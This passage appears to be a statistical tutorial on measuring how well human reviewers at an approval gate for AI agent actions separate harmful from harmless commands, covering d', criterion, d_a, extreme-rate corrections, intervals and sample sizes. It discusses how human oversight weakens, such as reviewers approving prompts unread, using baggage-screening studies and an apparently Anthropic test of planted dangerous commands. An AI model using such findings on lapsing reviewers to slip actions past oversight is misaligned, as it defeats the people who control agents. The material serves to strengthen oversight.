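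Computing d' and c from counts requires a rule for actions that the reviewer neither approved nor blocked, such as those passed to a colleague. The rule can affect c much more than d'. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people chatted by text with teammates, some of them undisclosed AI agents, and then judged each teammate as "human", "AI" or "not sure". The published rates count "not sure" as a failure to say "AI", which gives a d' of 0.117 and a c of about 0.54. Leaving out the "not sure" answers would raise d' only slightly, to about 0.125, but would lower c to 0.37. (The paper does not report c or this recalculation.) At an approval gate, a prompt that expires unanswered may count as a block if the question is how many harmful actions ran, but it is not evidence of how the reviewer decides.

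### When a rate is 0 or 1

If the reviewer blocks all 20 harmful actions, H is 1 and the formulas fail. The normal curve never reaches zero, so no finite point has all of the area to its left. z(1) is therefore infinite, which makes d' infinite and c minus infinity. The formulas also fail when F is 0, because z(0) is minus infinity.

Luck can easily produce such rates. A reviewer who blocks 90% of harmful actions in the long run will block 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. One who blocks 1% of harmless actions will block none of 200 about 13% of the time.

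The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of blocks and 1 to each total:

H = (harmful actions blocked + 0.5) / (harmful actions + 1)

F = (harmless actions blocked + 0.5) / (harmless actions + 1)

For 20 blocks out of 20, the corrected hit rate is 20.5/21, or 0.976. The correction applies to every table, including those without extreme rates. In the running example, it changes H to 0.595 and F to 0.062, so d' falls from 1.81 to 1.78 and c stays at 0.65.

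An alternative is to replace only the extreme rates, changing 0 to 1/(2N) and 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of actions behind that rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two rules by simulating observers with known d', 10,000 times for each combination of settings. The log-linear correction always gave an average d' below the true value and was usually less biased. Replacing only extreme rates could make the average too high or too low. When the true d' was 3 and F was 0.05, with 100 trials, the average estimate was 2.98 with the log-linear correction and 3.12 with replacement.

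Both rules did much worse for observers who said "yes" to almost everything. With a true d' of 1, an F of 0.95 and 100 trials, replacing extreme rates gave an average d' of 0.56. A calculation that isn't in the paper gives about 0.62 for the log-linear correction in the same conditions. It assumes 50 trials of each kind, and with that assumption it also reproduces Hautus's 0.56 for replacing extreme rates. Sensitivity is therefore hard to measure with either rule when a reviewer blocks nearly everything.

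Most reviewers at an approval gate probably have the opposite habit. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, repeat an earlier objection that Hautus's conditions were unrealistic, and they prefer to replace only extreme rates. The table below gives the average error in d' for a reviewer who sees 20 harmful actions, calculated from the binomial distribution assuming F is known exactly.

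| True hit rate | Error with log-linear correction | Error when replacing only 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| 0.90 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| 0.95 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| 0.99 | −0.44 | −0.43 |

Neither rule is more accurate in every row, and both fail at a hit rate of 0.99 because, with twenty actions, the corrected rate can't exceed about 0.976. The error in c is half the error in sensitivity and has the opposite sign, so in the last row the reviewer also looks more reluctant to block than they are. The log-linear correction is still the better default, since it adjusts every table of counts the same way and tends to understate a reviewer's sensitivity. Choosing the rule before seeing the data matters more than which rule is chosen, and publishing the raw counts lets others apply the one they prefer.

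Leaving a perfect hit rate almost uncorrected distorts d' and c far more. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested AI models on 198 portraits. Claude Fable 5 flagged all 132 AI-generated portraits and 23% of the real photographs. Its d' was 3.41 and its c was −0.97 with the log-linear correction, compared with 5.50 and −2.00 without it. The uncorrected d' should be infinite. Capping the hit rate at 0.999999 gives roughly 5.50, so that value depends on the choice of cap. For models whose scores were not close to perfect, the correction changed d' by 0.07 or less.

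### Standard errors and simple intervals

If decisions are independent, the observed hit rate varies from one sample to the next with a variance of H(1 − H)/n, where n is the number of harmful actions. The z-transform then stretches that variation by an amount that depends on the height of the normal curve, φ. Where the curve is low, near rates of 0 and 1, a small change in the rate produces a large change in z. Adding the contributions from harmful and harmless actions gives the approximate variance of d':

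Var(d') ≈ H(1 − H) / [n_harmful × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n_harmless × φ(z(F))²]

The criterion is minus half the sum of z(H) and z(F), and halving a quantity divides its variance by four:

Var(c) = Var(d') / 4

In the running example, φ(z(0.60)) is 0.386 and φ(z(0.06)) is 0.119. (In a spreadsheet, φ is NORM.S.DIST with the second argument set to FALSE.)

- The harmful actions contribute 0.24 / (20 × 0.149), or 0.080.
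- The harmless actions contribute 0.0564 / (200 × 0.0142), or 0.020.

The variance of d' is therefore 0.100, and its square root, 0.32, is the standard error. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.81 gives a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 2.4. The standard error of c is 0.16, so its 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.96. This reviewer is fairly clearly reluctant to block, but their sensitivity could be anywhere from mediocre to quite good.

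In *The sampling distribution of d'*, Miller (1996) checked the formula against an exact calculation. For a reviewer who sees 20 harmful actions and 200 harmless ones, there are 4,221 possible tables of counts (21 × 201). A computer can calculate d' and the probability for each table, which together give the whole distribution of d'. If the true blocking rates are 0.60 for harmful actions and 0.06 for harmless ones, the standard error is about 0.33, close to the formula's 0.32. Miller found the formula's intervals quite accurate when d' was at most 2.5 and there were more than 50 to 100 trials of each kind.

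In practice the true rates are unknown, and using the observed rates in the formula can greatly overestimate the variance. Suero and colleagues simulated 72 conditions, 100,000 times each. With a true d' of 3, a criterion half a unit from neutral and 30 trials of each kind, the formula overestimated the variance by 140% on average. This happens because the formula divides by the square of φ, which is tiny when an observed rate is close to 0 or 1. Miller's method, using the same observed rates, was never off by more than 18% on average. Suero and colleagues recommend it for both d' and c and provide R code for d'.

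The formula also assumes that the counts were observed, not estimated from a sample. In the earlier audit example, experts checked every block but only a tenth of the approvals. Treating the estimated totals as observed counts gives a d' interval of about 1.7 to 2.2. This is too narrow, because uncertainty about the misses alone, based on four audited cases, gave a range of 1.4 to 2.7.

### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

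A bootstrap suits weighted audits like that one because it can repeat the audit's sampling. The analyst draws 100 cases at random from the audited blocks and 90 from the audited approvals, replacing each case before the next draw, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The program weights the approvals by ten, computes d' and c, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. About one resample in sixty will contain no misses, so the program needs a correction there too. It is sensible to add the 0.5 before weighting, since half an audited approval represents five real ones. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) provides R functions for the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, which adjusts the interval when the resampled values are lopsided or off-centre.

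A bootstrap resamples the observed results, so it is a poor choice after a perfect score. If the reviewer blocked 20 of 20 harmful actions, every resample will also show 20 of 20, and the interval will reflect only the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, F. Kim and colleagues' d' interval for Claude Fable 5, 3.10 to 3.75, is about as wide as uncertainty in F alone would make it. But a model with a true hit rate of 0.972 would still catch all 132 AI-generated portraits about once in forty attempts, and its d' would be only about 2.7. Neither calculation is in the paper.

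A Bayesian interval handles perfect scores better. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before seeing the data, and updates it with the counts. A common prior is the beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5, which updates to a beta distribution with parameters blocks + 0.5 and approvals + 0.5. Its mean is the log-linear corrected rate. The analyst draws several thousand values of H from the distribution for harmful actions and as many of F from the one for harmless actions, computes d' and c for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the d' values and of the c values as their intervals.

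For the reviewer who blocked 12 of 20 and 12 of 200, the result is almost the same as the simple interval. For one who blocked 20 of 20, the interval for H starts at about 0.88, which at an F of 0.06 corresponds to a d' of about 2.7. The interval's upper end comes mostly from the prior, because 20 trials are too few to distinguish a hit rate of 0.99 from one of 0.9999. So d' is probably above 2.7, by an unknown amount.

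### Repeated decisions on the same actions

All the intervals so far treat each decision as independent evidence. Suppose the 20 decisions on harmful actions came from only five actions, each shown four times. If one of these actions has a misleading explanation, the reviewer may miss it all four times, and those four misses provide little more evidence than one would. The simple interval is then too narrow for estimating how the reviewer handles harmful actions in general.

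A rough adjustment multiplies the part of the variance that comes from harmful actions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per action and ρ is the correlation between decisions on the same action. With four decisions per action and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 2.5, so the 20 decisions carry about as much information as 8 independent ones. The standard error of d' rises from 0.32 to 0.47, and the interval widens to about 0.9 to 2.7.

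If there are enough different actions, a bootstrap can make the adjustment without an estimate of ρ. It resamples whole actions, keeping all the decisions on each action together. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell AI-written texts from human ones, resampled whole groups of texts from the same source. Five actions are too few for this, because every resample would draw from the same five. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgments by AI overseers, but these came from 19 tasks, so the analysis clustered by task. More runs on the same tasks would have added little information about how the overseers handle new ones.

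Resampling single decisions does not account for dependence between them. Yan and colleagues report a bootstrap interval of −0.007 to 0.257 for the d' of 0.117 in the teammate experiment. The simple formula gives −0.01 to 0.25 from the same counts. The close match suggests that the bootstrap treated the 1,572 judgments as independent, although participants made two each on average and some judged the same teammate.

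Matched pairs of planted actions create a different dependence. A reviewer who is wary of deletions may block both the harmful deletion and the harmless one paired with it, so H and F rise together. The rise cancels out of d', which is a difference, but adds up in c. The formula therefore makes the interval for d' too wide and the one for c too narrow. A bootstrap should resample each pair as a unit. When several reviewers judge the same actions, decisions by the same reviewer are related, as are decisions about the same action, and a multilevel model can estimate both sources of variation.

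### How many harmful actions a study needs

Most organizations will want to know whether a reviewer has changed, which is harder than estimating the reviewer's d' in a single period. If two periods each have 20 harmful and 200 harmless actions, the standard error of d' is 0.32 in each period and the standard error of the difference is 0.45. The measured d' would have to change by about 0.9 for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true change were 0.5, the measured difference would be significant only about one time in five.

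The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that a real change of the stated size produces a significant result four times in five. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the change must be 2.80 times its standard error (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). If each harmful action contributes a variance of v_H = H(1 − H)/φ(z(H))², v_F is the same quantity for harmless actions, and Δ is the change in d' to be detected, the number of harmful actions needed in each period is:

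n_harmful = v_H / [½(Δ/2.80)² − v_F/n_harmless]

At a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.06, v_H is 1.61 and v_F is 3.97. With 2,000 harmless actions in each period, detecting a change of 0.5 in d' takes about 115 harmful actions per period. For a change in c, Δ in the formula is twice the change, because the standard error of c is half that of d'. Detecting a change of 0.5 in c therefore takes about 26 harmful actions per period.

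The difference is so large partly because 0.5 is a bigger change in c than in d'. Raising c by 0.5 with d' fixed lowers both z(H) and z(F) by 0.5, whereas lowering d' by 0.5 with c fixed lowers z(H) by only 0.25 and raises z(F) by 0.25. A study designed to detect that a reviewer has become more ready to approve actions may therefore be far too small to show whether they have become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

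More harmless traffic does little to help.

| Harmless actions per period | Harmful actions needed for a change of 0.5 in d' | Harmful actions needed for a change of 0.5 in c |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 202 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 135 | 27 |
| 2,000 | 115 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 25 |
| Unlimited | 101 | 25 |

Harmless actions only help estimate F, the rate at which the reviewer blocks without need. The estimate of H depends on the harmful actions alone, so their contribution to the variance of d' would remain even if F were known exactly. In the example with 20 harmful actions, an unlimited number of harmless ones would lower the standard error of d' from 0.32 to 0.28. Adding 20 more harmful actions instead would lower it to 0.25.

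At 20 minutes per re-review, experts would need about 705 hours for each period to label 115 harmful and 2,000 harmless actions from ordinary traffic. Using planted actions avoids most of that work.

These numbers assume independent decisions and rates that stay near 0.60 and 0.06. If the reviewer sees each harmful action several times, the study needs more decisions, by the same multiplier as before. If the hit rate is 0.95, there are so few misses to count that v_H rises to about 4.5 and the study needs about 320 harmful actions per period instead of 115. If F stays at 0.06, detecting a fall of 0.5 in d' from 1.81 takes about 115 harmful actions per period, while detecting a rise of 0.5 takes about 127.

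The number of harmful actions should also be similar in the two periods, as should the number of harmless ones, because the bias in d' depends on the sample size. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments that compared two groups of 20 people, all with a true d' of 2.56. One group had 20 trials of each kind and the other had 80 of each. The group with fewer trials appeared significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance alone should have produced that result in 2.5%. An organization that tests reviewers briefly one month and thoroughly the next could mistake the effect of sample size for a change in the reviewers' sensitivity.

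## Checking that the sensitivity measure does not move with the criterion

Uneven sample sizes or a shift in the criterion can make a reviewer's sensitivity appear to change when it hasn't. d' is independent of the criterion only under the equal-variance model. If harmful actions vary more in apparent danger than harmless ones, a reviewer who blocks less but is no better at telling harmful from harmless will get a higher d'.

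### When the curves differ in width

Harmful actions could easily vary more. Deleting a production database looks alarming, whereas changing one line of a permissions file may look routine, and both can be harmful. To allow for this, leave the harmless curve as it was, with a standard deviation of 1, so that z(F) is still −k. Then give the harmful curve a centre μ and a standard deviation σ of its own:

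z(H) = (μ − k)/σ

Writing s for 1/σ and replacing k with −z(F) gives:

z(H) = sμ + s z(F)

A graph of z(H) against z(F), called the z-transformed ROC, is therefore a straight line with slope s. The slope is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the harmful one. It equals 1 when the curves are equally wide, and a slope of 0.6 means that the harmful curve is about 1.67 times as wide. Subtracting z(F) from both sides shows what happens to the usual measure:

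d' = sμ + (1 − s)k

The cut-off drops out only if s is 1. At a slope of 0.6, raising the cut-off by one unit adds 0.4 to d'. A measure called d_a corrects for this by including the slope:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s z(F)]

This is the distance between the centres of the curves, divided by the root-mean-square of their standard deviations. When s is 1, it equals d'.

The next table follows one invented reviewer whose curves never change and have a slope of 0.6. Only the cut-off moves. (The calculations use unrounded hit rates.)

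| F | H | c | d' | d_a with s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.08 | 1.85 | 1.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 2.17 | 1.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.11 | 2.44 | 1.83 |

From the first row to the last, d' rises by about 0.6, more than the change of 0.5 that the studies in the previous section were designed to detect. The reviewer appears to have become better at recognizing harm, but is only more reluctant to block, and misses 45% of harmful actions instead of 16%. If the reluctance grew over a few hours, the rise in d' would look like improvement with practice. When the slope is above 1, a reviewer who blocks less appears to get worse instead.

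The criterion needs less repair. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* uses a version called c_a, which allows for unequal widths:

c_a = −√2 × s / [√(1 + s²) × (1 + s)] × [z(H) + z(F)]

For any fixed slope s, this is c multiplied by a constant (about 0.91 when s is 0.6), so a rise in c still means that the reviewer has become more reluctant to block.

### Baggage screeners told to be more cautious

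Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested whether sensitivity measures change when inspectors shift their criterion. They asked 31 certified airport screeners to judge 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item. The screeners knew half of these items from their training, and the rest were new to them. In two blocks of images, the screeners decided as they would at work. In the other two, they were instructed to pass a bag only if they could recognize every object in it as harmless.

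Ten screeners hardly changed how often they rejected bags, so the researchers excluded them, because the question was what happens to the measures when the criterion does move. The other 21 produced these averages:

| Items and instruction | H | F | d' | A' | d_a with s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, normal | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 0.916 | 2.03 |
| Known, cautious | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 0.899 | 2.08 |
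| New, normal | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.63 | 0.851 | 1.28 |
| New, cautious | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.817 | 1.19 |

Both d' and the related measure A' fell significantly under the cautious instruction. For d', the p-values were 0.041 for known items and 0.002 for new ones; for A', they were 0.034 and 0.017. The changes in d_a were small and not significant (p = 0.714 and 0.383). The researchers took the slope of 0.6 from earlier experiments that varied how often bags contained a target, so they didn't choose it to fit these results.

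The instruction may have changed more than the criterion. Screeners spent longer on each image, and their average time on correctly passed bags rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds. But extra time should have raised sensitivity, so it can't explain why d' fell. Eye-tracking showed that screeners looked at the prohibited item about equally often under both instructions. With only 21 people, the study can't rule out that the extra time produced a small real gain in sensitivity that d_a missed.

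A second experiment estimated the slope directly by having 124 other screeners rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after each decision. The average slope for the 122 with usable data was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.60), so equal widths were a poor assumption for this task.

When a shift in criterion changes d', collecting more data makes the error worse. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated memory experiments in which two conditions had the same sensitivity but different criteria. With a slope of 0.8, 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, d' differed significantly between the conditions in practically every experiment. This false result would also replicate, because the same shift in criterion would produce it again. When they estimated the slope from each participant's ratings, d_a gave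 false positives about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, found the same contrast between d' and d_a in a large memory experiment with real participants.

### Measures called assumption-free

Researchers often choose A' because they believe it avoids assumptions about the shape of the curves. When H is at least F, its formula is:

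A' = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A' estimates the area under the whole ROC curve from a single point. That area is how often the reviewer would correctly pick the harmful action when given one harmful and one harmless action, which is about 90% of the time for the invented reviewer above. But many different curves pass through any one point, and the formula for A' has to favour some of them. *Triangles in ROC space* (Macmillan and Creelman, 1996) showed that A' roughly matches logistic curves when sensitivity is low and rectangular ones when it is high. In its sample of 40 articles citing the papers behind A' and a related measure of bias, 28 used the measures on data, and 25 of those justified the choice by the measures' supposed lack of assumptions.

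In the three rows of the invented example, A' is 0.89, 0.90 and 0.88, so it rises and then falls as the reviewer becomes more reluctant. These differences look small because the scale is compressed near its top. The simple difference H − F also changes with the criterion, staying near 0.65 in the first two rows and dropping to 0.54 in the third.

The true area under an ROC curve requires no assumption about the curve's shape, but a study observes only a few points on it. The usual method joins those points with straight lines, which leaves out some of the area, and the amount left out depends on where the points lie. Sterchi and colleagues found no significant change in the area estimated this way between their two instructions. In Levi and colleagues' simulations, however, this estimate gave many false positives after large shifts in the criterion. A study can reasonably report it next to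 d_a, but not as a neutral check on d_a.

### Estimating the slope from ratings

Estimating the slope takes at least two points on the same reviewer's ROC curve. The easiest way to get them is to ask for a grade with each decision. The reviewer approves or blocks as usual and then marks the decision as unsure, fairly sure or certain, which gives six ordered classes. Suppose a reviewer grades 100 harmful and 400 harmless actions:

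| Response | Harmful | Harmless | Cumulative H | Cumulative F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, certain | 55 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Block, fairly sure | 6 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Block, unsure | 9 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Approve, unsure | 14 | 60 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Approve, fairly sure | 9 | 120 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Approve, certain | 7 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each row except the last shows what the two rates would have been if the reviewer had blocked everything in that row and the rows above. The third row shows the rates for the reviewer's actual decisions. If the audit sampled cases unevenly, the counts need to be weighted before the rates are calculated.

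The analyst converts the five pairs of rates to z-scores, plots z(H) against z(F), and fits a line. Ordinary least squares (the SLOPE function in a spreadsheet) gives a slope of 0.58. With that slope, the actual decision (H = 0.70, F = 0.05) has a d_a of about 1.81, compared with a d' of 2.17.

Maximum likelihood is better for the final estimate, because cumulative points share data and the extreme ones are less precise. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) describe the steps in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*. For any candidate values of μ, σ and the five cut-offs, the model predicts the probability of each response to harmful and to harmless actions. The program multiplies each count by the logarithm of its predicted probability, sums the results, and adjusts the values to maximize the total. The slope is then 1/σ. Miyoshi and colleagues used R's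 optim function and added a small constant to every cell so that empty cells would not disrupt the fit.

If the points on the plot bend clearly away from a line, two normal curves describe the data poorly and d_a isn't reliable either. Lapses can cause such a bend. If a reviewer automatically approves a tenth of all prompts and grades those approvals "certain", the cumulative hit rate can't rise above about 0.90, however many of the other rows count as blocks. The line then flattens at the right-hand end, and the fitted slope is too low.

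#### How many cases a slope needs

For the table above, the standard error of the slope is about 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. With 20 harmful and 200 harmless actions in similar proportions, the standard error would be about 0.2 and the interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 1. A sample of that size can hardly distinguish the baggage screeners' slope from the slope of 1 that equal widths would give.

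Levi and colleagues advise using closer to 128 trials than 64 per condition, with at least three usable points for each person in each condition. They had the most trouble with strict criteria, because points with a cumulative false-alarm rate of zero drop out of the fit. The same will happen with reviewers who rarely block harmless actions, so the scale should have several grades of approval, where most of the usable points will come from.

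To compare two periods, Levi and colleagues estimate the slope in each, average the two, and use the average for both. This stops random error in the slopes from creating a difference in d_a. If the slopes clearly differ, the mix of actions may have changed, and a single number can't describe the change in the reviewer. A bootstrap interval for d_a should re-estimate the slope in every resample, because otherwise it leaves out the slope's uncertainty.

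### Sessions with instructed criteria

Ratings assume that reviewers grade their confidence using the same impression of danger that led them to approve or block. Testers can avoid this assumption by having reviewers work through comparable sets of actions under different instructions, such as "block only if you're convinced it is harmful" and "approve only if you can explain every part of the command". Each set gives one point from actual decisions, and two points give a slope:

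s = [z(H₂) − z(H₁)] / [z(F₂) − z(F₁)]

For the items that were new to Sterchi and colleagues' screeners, the group averages give a slope of (0.55 − 0.20)/(−0.67 + 1.34), or about 0.53. This is only an illustration, since averaging across people can distort the curve. The screeners' individual slopes for new items had a mean of 0.49, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.78.

The method takes more work than ratings, because every point needs its own set of harmful and harmless actions. It also relies on reviewers following the instruction, which a third of the screeners hardly did. If the two false-block rates are close, the formula divides by a number near zero and the slope is almost meaningless. Testers should use only planted actions or copies of old prompts, since an instruction to block less would let real harm through.

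### Coding "ask a colleague"

Some approval gates let the reviewer pass a prompt to somebody else. Treating this as a middle response, between blocking and approving, can provide a second point without any ratings. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 harmful and 400 harmless actions and responds like this:

| Response | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 60 | 16 | 79% |
| Ask a colleague | 15 | 44 | 25% |
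| Approve | 25 | 340 | 7% |

Counting only blocks gives H = 0.60 and F = 0.04, so d' is 2.00 and c is 0.75. Counting requests for help as blocks too gives H = 0.75 and F = 0.15, and d' falls to 1.71 and c to 0.18. The line through these two points in z-coordinates has a slope of 0.59, which gives a d_a of about 1.57 at both points. The two d_a values have to match because the slope was calculated from the same two points. A third point, perhaps from splitting approvals into "certain" and "unsure", would make it possible to test whether d_a stays constant as the criterion moves.

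Coding requests for help as the middle of the danger scale makes sense only if reviewers ask when an action seems moderately dangerous. The last column offers a quick check, because the share of harmful actions among those passed on should fall between the other two, as it does here. Reviewers may also ask because they can't open a folder or don't know a programming language, and these requests don't belong in the middle of the scale. A short list of reasons for asking would let the analyst separate these requests from the rest. The colleague's decision affects how well the gate works, but it isn't part of the first reviewer's sensitivity.

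### Why the slope from baggage images may not fit

None of these experiments involved people reviewing agent actions, and slopes differ between tasks and between people. According to Levi and colleagues, slopes in memory tests average about 0.8, though individuals range from 0.5 to above 1. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?* reports average slopes of 0.86 and 1.07 for two versions of a memory task. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* shows that one listener's ratings fit equal widths and another's clearly don't.

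Sterchi and colleagues suggest that the harmful curve is wide in baggage screening because some prohibited items are much harder to recognize than others. Harmful agent actions may vary just as much. But the harmless actions in a review queue differ from ordinary bags because a flagger picked them out as risky. They may range from plainly routine actions to commands that look disastrous until the reviewer checks which folder they affect, which would widen the harmless curve and push the slope towards or above 1. If testers plant only blatantly harmful commands, the harmful curve will be narrower than in real work, and the slope from the test won't apply to the queue.

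A fixed low slope is especially doubtful for weak reviewers. When s is below 1, H eventually falls below F as F rises, meaning the reviewer blocks harmless actions more often than harmful ones. For the invented reviewer with a d_a of 1.83, this happens only when F exceeds 0.999, but for a reviewer with a slope of 0.6 and a d_a of about 0.5, it happens once F exceeds 0.84. Sterchi and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to expect slopes closer to 1 when sensitivity is low, a pattern memory researchers have found repeatedly.

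### When the log records only approve or block

A single pair of H and F can't reveal the slope, so the honest course is to report d_a under several. For X-ray screening, Sterchi and colleagues recommend 0.5 and 1. For agent actions, where the slope could be above 1, it is sensible to add a value such as 1.2. Suppose the first two rows of the earlier example came from two successive months:

| Assumed slope | d_a, first month (F = 0.20, H = 0.84) | d_a, second month (F = 0.05, H = 0.70) | Change |
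|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 1.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.86 | 2.03 | +0.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.85 | 2.17 | +0.32 |
| 1.2 | 1.83 | 2.26 | +0.44 |

The reviewer's sensitivity fell slightly, stayed the same or rose, depending on the assumed slope. These data show a shift in criterion but don't establish whether sensitivity changed. The slope at which the change is zero, given by the two-point formula above, is worth reporting. If it lies far outside the plausible range, every plausible slope gives the same direction of change.

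If H rises while F falls, d_a rises at every positive slope, though by an uncertain amount. Levi and colleagues give a rule of thumb for old data. When slopes are below 1, a shift towards saying "yes" lowers d', so a condition with both more "yes" responses and a higher d' probably reflects a real difference. At the gate, this would apply to a reviewer who blocks more actions and whose d' also rises.

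Most logs already contain response times, which can stand in for the missing confidence ratings on some tasks. Miyoshi and colleagues treated faster answers as more confident ones in 11 datasets from visual detection tasks, with 1,152 people in all. The average d_a was 1.36 using response times and 1.43 using confidence ratings, and the two estimates agreed closely across individuals. The average d' was much higher, at 1.85, and it overstated sensitivity most for people with strict criteria. But the method failed on memory tasks, where response times carried much less information about whether an answer was right, and Miyoshi and colleagues advise against using it there. It could also mislead at an approval gate, where a reviewer may be slow to block an action because they checked it carefully, and have no doubt about the decision. Until somebody compares the two methods on reviewers of agent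 actions, a slope from response times is best treated as one more assumed value in the table.

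## Measuring change within a session

A reviewer may read prompts carefully at the start of a session but approve them by reflex an hour later. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with results consistent with this. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

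Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to support replacing most permission prompts with its own classifier, a model that decides which actions to block. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of how long the session had lasted. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so a bad approval would have had no consequences for them. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not for what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

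Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it depended on how people worked, those who click through prompts quickly would be over-represented after prompt 50. Suppose careful testers block 20% of dangerous commands throughout a session and hasty ones block 5%. An early group that is four-fifths careful would block 17%, and a late group made up of hasty testers would block 5%, even though no one's behavior had changed. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of either group. With 100 people in the late group, the 95% interval around 5% would run from about 2% to 11%.

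### What the missing false-block rate could hide

Even if the same people did get worse, we can't tell how from the hit rate alone. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands. The nearest figure is that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Those users are different people doing different work, and some of their rejections are justified, but 3% can stand in for F, the false-block rate, early in a session. The calculations below are not Anthropic's.

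| Period | H | Assumed F | d' | c | What would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 | |
| Late | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 | Sensitivity only |
| Late | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 | 71% of prompts approved unread |
| Late | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 | Criterion only |

If F stays at 3%, the cut-off for blocking hasn't moved and the testers have lost most of their ability to recognize danger. The criterion c still rises in that row, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves when the curves get closer together. For c to stay at 1.42, F would have to rise to about 12%. If F falls to 0.5%, the testers recognize danger as well as before but need to see more of it before they block. If F falls to 0.9%, they read only 29% of the prompts but judge those exactly as before.

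These explanations call for different remedies. Clearer prompts might help a reviewer who can no longer tell the commands apart, but would not help one who has stopped reading. With 80% power at the 5% significance level, distinguishing false-block rates of 3% and 0.5% requires about 430 harmless prompts in each period. Distinguishing 0.9% from 0.5% requires more than 7,000, so a study needs other evidence to tell whether a reviewer is approving prompts unread or has adopted a stricter criterion for blocking.

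The comparison with the classifier also uses only hit rates, and a classifier can raise its hit rate by blocking more of everything, though that can't explain the whole gap. If the testers' overall false-block rate was 3%, the classifier would have to block about two-thirds of harmless commands to be no better than they were at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. Users would soon notice that much blocking, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier is very probably better at recognizing these particular commands, but the published figures don't show by how much.

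### How unread approvals distort both measures

Suppose a reviewer examines a share e of the prompts and lapses on the rest, approving them unread. The reviewer can then block only actions in the examined share:

observed H = e × H

observed F = e × F

If the reviewer from the earlier examples, with H at 0.60 and F at 0.06, starts approving half the prompts without reading them, the observed rates fall to 0.30 and 0.03. The computed d' drops from 1.81 to 1.36 and c rises from 0.65 to 1.20. The reviewer seems to have become less able to recognize harm and more reluctant to block, even though their judgement of the prompts they read is unchanged.

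The ratio of H to F also stays at ten to one. This ratio is a useful first check because a stricter criterion raises it under the equal-variance model, while a loss of sensitivity with a fixed cut-off lowers it. A constant ratio doesn't prove that lapses are responsible, since a small loss of sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion can produce the same figures.

Some inattentive reviewers may deny a prompt just to get rid of it. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, allow for this with a guess rate g, the chance of answering "yes" during a lapse. Applied to the gate, where "yes" means block, their model becomes:

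observed H = e × H + (1 − e) × g

observed F = e × F + (1 − e) × g

The model has four unknowns (sensitivity, cut-off, lapse rate and guess rate), but a log of approvals and blocks gives only two rates. Setting the guess rate, g, to zero is reasonable if inattentive reviewers nearly always approve, but it still leaves three unknowns.

If a test command is so obviously harmful that nobody who read it would approve it, the approval rate shows how often reviewers didn't read the prompt. Anthropic called its test commands "clearly dangerous", and under that assumption its testers left 83% of prompts unread early in a session and 95% later on. But some testers may have read the command and approved it anyway because the project wasn't theirs.

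### Why detection falls with time

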